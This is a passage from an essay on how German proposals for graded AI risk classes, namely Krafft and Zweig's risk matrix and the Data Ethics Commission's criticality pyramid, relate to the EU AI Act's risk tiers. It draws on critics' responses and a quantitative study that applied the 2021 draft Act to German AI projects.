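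But the commission took only part of the pyramid from data protection law. It wanted more flexible rules for algorithms, fitted more closely to the risk. For example, it proposed replacing the regulation's basic ban on fully automated decisions with graded safeguards. That left room for a model from outside data protection law, and Krafft and Zweig already had one.

The 2018 reports by the Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs and the German Informatics Society are less likely sources of the pyramid's levels, at least if Krafft and Zweig were right that neither report did much to distinguish systems by risk.

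Most plausibly, the commission took the idea of graded classes, and perhaps the two-part account of harm, from Krafft and Zweig, and most of the duties from other sources. This would fit both Heesen and colleagues' sentence and the large differences between the two designs. A brief search found no statement by Krafft on what the commission owed to the matrix, but that absence is not evidence either way.

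### Early objections

The digital industry association Bitkom saw the pyramid as a step towards overregulation. In its *Stellungnahme Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (April 2020), it complained that the commission attributed a potential for harm even to the algorithm in a drinks machine. Bitkom thought the commission should have stated more clearly that algorithms are not dangerous in themselves. It warned that general regulation on this basis would create bureaucracy that helps nobody and could undermine the government's own strategy for promoting AI.

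A drinks machine would almost certainly sit at level 1, where the commission wanted no special measures, so the example does little damage to the proposal. The commission had also warned against rigid and detailed laws that would slow German innovation. Bitkom's point about scope is stronger. If the pyramid covers all software, somebody has to assign every piece of it to a level, and a system needs only "some" potential for harm to reach level 2, which would require a published risk assessment. How many ordinary products would reach level 2 depends on criteria that the commission left to lawmakers.

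The commission wanted lawmakers to define a single test for all fields. Existing authorities, such as those responsible for finance or health, would then supervise systems with the help of a new national centre of expertise. But the short version does not specify whether the operator or the authority first assigns a system to a level. If the operator does, the procedure has a gap, because the duty to assess a system's risks starts at level 2, but an operator can only know that its system belongs there after assessing the risks.

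Another objection is that a single scale of five levels is too simple. Two systems can be on the same level, one because it causes grave damage in rare cases and the other because it often causes slight damage, yet they may need different rules. The commission offered the five levels only as a "first step" and expected more detailed rules for each field, which partly answers the objection.

Heesen and colleagues later kept the commission's term but moved back towards two axes. They would judge how critical a system is by how badly it could harm people's lives and other important legal interests, and by how much freedom individuals have in choosing and using it. The second criterion is much closer to the vertical axis of Krafft and Zweig's matrix than to anything in the pyramid.

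They also described a problem that affects the commission's definition. Safety engineers can calculate the likelihood of an accident when they know how a system is built and have reliable data on how often its parts fail. With AI systems, people often only suspect what could go wrong, and the harm may be a violation of rights that nobody can express as a failure rate. Likelihood is half of the commission's measure of harm, and regulators often cannot estimate it for new systems. Krafft, Zweig and König avoided this problem in their 2020 revision by replacing probability with the "scope" for things to go wrong.

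## From the pyramid to the EU AI Act, and Krafft's view of the result

The Data Ethics Commission called for an EU regulation on algorithmic systems rather than regulation by Germany alone, with general rules for all fields and further laws for the details. In *A.I. Regulation Is Coming Soon. Here's What the Future May Hold*, published in Fortune on 24 October 2019, the day after the report appeared, Meyer (2019) advised readers to look to Berlin to see how the world might regulate AI. German privacy rules had already fed into the General Data Protection Regulation, so he had some reason to expect Germany to influence EU law again. The EU did adopt risk tiers, but much of their content came from elsewhere.

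### The White Paper and its critics

The European Commission's White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, describes the Data Ethics Commission's proposal as a five-level system, running from no regulation for the most harmless AI to a complete ban on the most dangerous. It cites the proposal as a reason for the EU to act rather than as a model to follow. The description appears in a passage about national governments going their own way, which also mentions a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification scheme and ends with a warning that the single market could fragment.

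The White Paper itself divided applications into two groups, high-risk and everything else. An application would be high-risk if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and in its particular use. Software for scheduling hospital appointments would normally not qualify, because its mistakes do little damage. Recruitment and remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) would count as high-risk in every sector.

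High-risk applications would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. In choosing these requirements, the European Commission drew on the ethics guidelines that its High-Level Expert Group had published in April 2019, six months before the German report.

One suggestion in the White Paper does resemble the matrix. Regulators judging how risky a use is could ask whether people can reasonably avoid its effects, which is close to Krafft and Zweig's question of whether people can get a second judgement. But the White Paper gives no source for the idea, and a neighbouring criterion, "legal or similarly significant effects", echoes data protection law.

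In its *Evaluierung* (2020), the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) called the approach binary and regretted that it did not have several risk classes. vzbv also wanted the definition of risk to include economic harm and effects on society. It concluded that the EU and the German government had barely implemented the Data Ethics Commission's recommendation on graded regulation.

The German government took a similar position in its response to the White Paper. According to Global Government Forum's *Germany urges tightening of draft European AI regs*, the government was concerned that only "high-risk" applications would have to meet special requirements. vzbv later confirmed that the government had argued for finer grading, but found that it was as reluctant as the EU to make transparency and traceability compulsory. The government therefore supported the principle behind the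 pyramid, but not the Data Ethics Commission's whole programme.

Others wanted more tiers too. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS 2020) asked for a "more robust and nuanced" classification and for rules that would protect society as a whole. Its example was predictive policing, which can slowly turn a neighbourhood into a heavily patrolled area without discriminating against any identifiable person. Krafft and Zweig had made much the same point about harms that go beyond the sum of individual cases. Because several bodies had asked for similar changes, it is hard to credit the later change to Germany alone.

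### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its impact assessment had compared several options, from a voluntary label to binding requirements for all AI, and favoured binding rules for high-risk systems only. The proposal also added bans above the high-risk tier and light transparency duties outside it. This structure was much closer to the pyramid than the White Paper's had been.

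vzbv, in its *Evaluierung* (2021), acknowledged that the EU now had a graded system with several risk classes, but called it unbalanced and full of gaps. It thought the bans were too narrow and the list of high-risk uses too short. For example, the list left out systems that insurers use as "lie detectors". vzbv also complained that operators would not have to publish a risk assessment, which the Data Ethics Commission had wanted from level 2 upwards.

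The AI Act's high-risk tier has an older source than either German scheme. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traces it to the New Legislative Framework, an EU approach, begun in 1985, to regulating products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under it, a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. The AI Act likewise places most of its high-risk duties on the "provider", the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, whereas the duties Krafft and Zweig proposed fell on the operator.

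Product law also explains why the Act requires checks on high-risk systems before they reach the market. The pyramid had an approval stage too, but the EU need not have taken the idea from there. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine also has more than one possible source. The Data Ethics Commission wanted such labels, but the High-Level Expert Group had already asked for something similar.

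### The tiers of the Act

The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. It bans eight practices, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* published by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did.

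A system can become high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. One is through product law: the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent check before sale. The other is through Annex III, which names particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
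- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

Software is not high-risk just because it is used in one of these areas. For example, software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but software that plans the staff canteen's menu isn't.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that Article 6(3) gives them some flexibility. A use on the list is exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, so few ADM systems in Krafft and Zweig's sense could benefit.

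Article 50 adds transparency duties for systems such as chatbots and tools that generate deepfakes. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, so the tiers overlap. The Act imposes almost no duties for spam filters and most other software.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. The same model can write a clothing advert and sort job applications. These uses have different positions on Krafft and Zweig's chart, and the model itself has no position. The pyramid has the same difficulty, because it also assesses a system in the context where it is used.

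*Design of a Quality Management System based on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes these models as a challenge for the Act's risk categories and discusses a 2022 proposal to treat them all as high-risk. A draft from November 2022 partly adopted this approach, applying high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems unless the provider had excluded every high-risk use in its instructions.

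Lawmakers eventually chose a different design. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. This threshold measures the model's scale, not its use. A company that builds a recruitment tool on the model must still classify the tool by its use.

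### Four uses in three schemes

The table compares where four uses fall. "Stated" means the scheme or its creators placed the use there. "Inferred" means the placement follows from their criteria.

| Use | Risk matrix (2019) | Criticality pyramid | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendations, such as clothing adverts | Class 0 (stated) | Level 1 or 2 (inferred) | No specific duties (inferred) |
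| Targeted job adverts | Class 2 (stated) | Level 3 (inferred) | High-risk (stated) |
| Targeted election adverts | Class 3 (stated) | Level 3 or 4 (inferred) | Probably high-risk (inferred) |
| Social scoring | Class 4 (stated, for China's citizen score) | Level 5 (inferred) | Prohibited, under the conditions in Article 5 (stated) |

The placements in the pyramid are the least certain, because its levels have no clear thresholds. Social scoring is the easiest to place, given what the commission wrote about human dignity.

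The schemes agree most at the lowest and highest levels of risk. In between, the Act is stricter on job adverts than the matrix was. Krafft and Zweig would have given inspectors access to training data only from class 3 upwards. Under the Act, the authorities can demand the training data of any high-risk system and, in some circumstances, its source code. This access is close to what Krafft and Zweig meant by traceability.

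How the Act treats election adverts depends heavily on the wording of its high-risk list. The 2021 proposal did not mention such adverts. Lawmakers later added systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but exempted tools that only help to organise a campaign and do not expose voters directly to their output. Software that chooses which voters see which advert is probably high-risk, although a campaign might argue that it only organises distribution. A separate EU regulation also restricts the targeting of political advertising.

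### What a fixed list gains and loses

The main advantage of a list is legal certainty. Even Krafft's colleague Hauer, who helped revise the matrix in 2020, called it a "major drawback" that companies cannot tell exactly where one class of the matrix ends and the next begins (*Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, doctoral thesis, Kaiserslautern, 2024). Under the Act, a company selling targeted job adverts can look them up in Annex III. The list also settles who decides, which Krafft and Zweig had left partly open.

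In practice, the Act does not provide complete certainty. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of people who have to classify AI systems at work, describes the Act's rules as complex and requiring specialist knowledge to apply. Its researchers built an online tool to guide users through the classification questions.

A list also leaves out some of the circumstances that mattered most to Krafft and Zweig. They wrote that telematics car insurance would become much riskier if drivers could no longer choose an ordinary tariff. The Act lists the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk, but not the pricing of car insurance. A telematics tariff would therefore not become high-risk under that entry even if every insurer in Germany adopted one.

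The matrix and the Act differ in the same way on human review. In the matrix, the chance to have a person review a decision can lower a system's class. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by the Swiss data law website datenrecht.ch, human involvement alone does not change whether a listed use is high-risk. The Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems. A company therefore cannot escape the rules by employing someone to approve every decision without checking it, but it also gets no credit in the classification for a good appeals process.

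Lists go out of date too. The European Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. Article 7 requires it to consider, among other factors, whether people can reasonably opt out of a system's outcome and how easily the outcome can be reversed. These two factors are similar to the matrix's vertical axis and the pyramid's criterion of reversibility. In the Act, however, they guide changes to the list and do not decide an individual system's tier.

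### Krafft's study of the Act

*Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (Hauer, Krafft et al., 2023) is Krafft's most detailed published assessment of the Act. Its other two authors are the legal scholar Andreas Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Zweig. In February 2020, two of the four spoke to the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI about the need for regulation. Opponents replied that any regulation would go too far, but neither side had figures. The study tried to provide some by applying the April 2021 draft of the Act to real projects.

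They used a public database of AI products and projects in Germany, run by Plattform Lernende Systeme, which had 760 entries when they received it in autumn 2019. They removed duplicates, entries without recognisable AI and descriptions too vague to classify. Hauer, Krafft and Sesing-Wagenpfeil each classified the remaining projects independently, in batches of 50, and met after every batch to discuss disagreements. If a project fitted more than one tier, they chose the strictest.

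They agreed on a tier for 514 projects. For 311 of these (60.5 per cent), all three had chosen the same tier before discussion, compared with the 26 per cent they calculated for random choices. The computer scientists struggled most with legal terms and references to other laws, while the lawyer struggled with the technology. The researchers concluded that classification needs both kinds of expertise.

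No project fell under the bans. The draft would have classified 160 projects (31.1 per cent) as high-risk and imposed only transparency duties on another 39 (7.6 per cent). The remaining 315 (61.3 per cent) would have been low-risk. The abstract gives the regulated share as "about 30%", which matches only the high-risk projects. Adding those with transparency duties brings the share to 38.7 per cent.

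Product law accounted for 135 of the 160 high-risk ratings, and 98 of these were for medical devices, which were already strictly regulated. Another 25 projects, about one in 20 of the whole sample, were high-risk because of the uses listed in Annex III, the part of the Act most like Krafft's own classes. Six projects came under employment and one under essential services, the category that includes credit scoring, so the study provides little information about the systems that first interested Krafft.

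Another 21 projects defeated the researchers, mostly because the draft was unclear:

- In eight cases, they could not decide whether something was a "safety component". One was a hearing aid that used AI to reduce noise.
- In six cases, they could not agree on what counts as "interaction" with a person.
- In four cases, they could not tell whether a failure might endanger the power supply.
- The other three each raised a problem of their own. One was an advertising screen that sorted passers-by into categories. The heading in Annex III mentioned categorising people, but the text below it covered only identifying them.

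Even if all 21 belonged in a regulated tier, the regulated share would only rise to about 41 per cent.

Some of the "safety component" cases involved software that predicts when machines will need maintenance. A wrong prediction may do no harm if the factory still does its ordinary checks. But Hauer and colleagues expected factories to drop those checks as they came to trust the software, which would make the software critical to safety. They criticised the draft for ignoring such changes. Krafft and Zweig used the same kind of reasoning in their socioinformatic analysis.

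They also objected to the rule for extending Annex III. A new use had to be at least as risky as one already on the list, but the draft did not define how risky that was. Moderately risky uses could never be added, even if they needed some regulation. Hauer and colleagues also doubted that everything in the lowest tier was harmless, citing weather forecasting and smart-home systems.

Hauer and colleagues saw no sign that the Act would overregulate AI, but they wanted clearer wording. They warned that the percentages should be taken with "a large grain of salt". Companies and researchers had entered their own projects in the database, which did not systematically cover government uses. Prohibited systems are also unlikely to be listed there, and the data predate the boom in generative AI. A low share of regulated systems also does not refute vzbv's complaint that the Act regulates too few.

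Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, pointed out that the European Commission expected a much lower share of AI systems, only 10 per cent, to be high-risk. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, doubted this because the definition was so broad. The 31 per cent that Hauer and colleagues found supports his doubt, but only weakly, because their sample was not representative. appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets* later used a language model to classify the riskiest use of each of 628 German AI start-ups, and recommended that the EU revisit its assumptions about the share of high-risk systems.

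Hauer and colleagues attributed the Act's tiers to the European Commission's comparison of policy options and did not describe the Act as derived from the matrix. They wrote that "numerous other proposals" had also followed a risk-based approach, but gave the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines as their example, not the matrix or the pyramid. They also welcomed the November 2022 draft's rules for general-purpose systems and thought these rules would largely solve the problem of systems with several uses, but lawmakers later replaced them.

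### The position in December 2026

The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, as *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) sets out. The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The proposal was part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to remove overlaps between EU digital laws and cut paperwork. The postponement would affect the high-risk tier, where the Act comes closest to the duties in Krafft and Zweig's upper classes.

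The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. For most other systems in Germany, the federal government's draft implementing law gives the leading role to the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. In 2021, vzbv hoped that the new German authority would have enough resources to act as the centre of expertise the Data Ethics Commission wanted.

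*Studying AI Act Mentions* offers some early evidence of how developers have responded to the Act. It searched more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI, along with a million discussions and 73 million recorded changes. Explicit references to the Act were rare, and most stated who was responsible for complying without explaining how anyone had complied.
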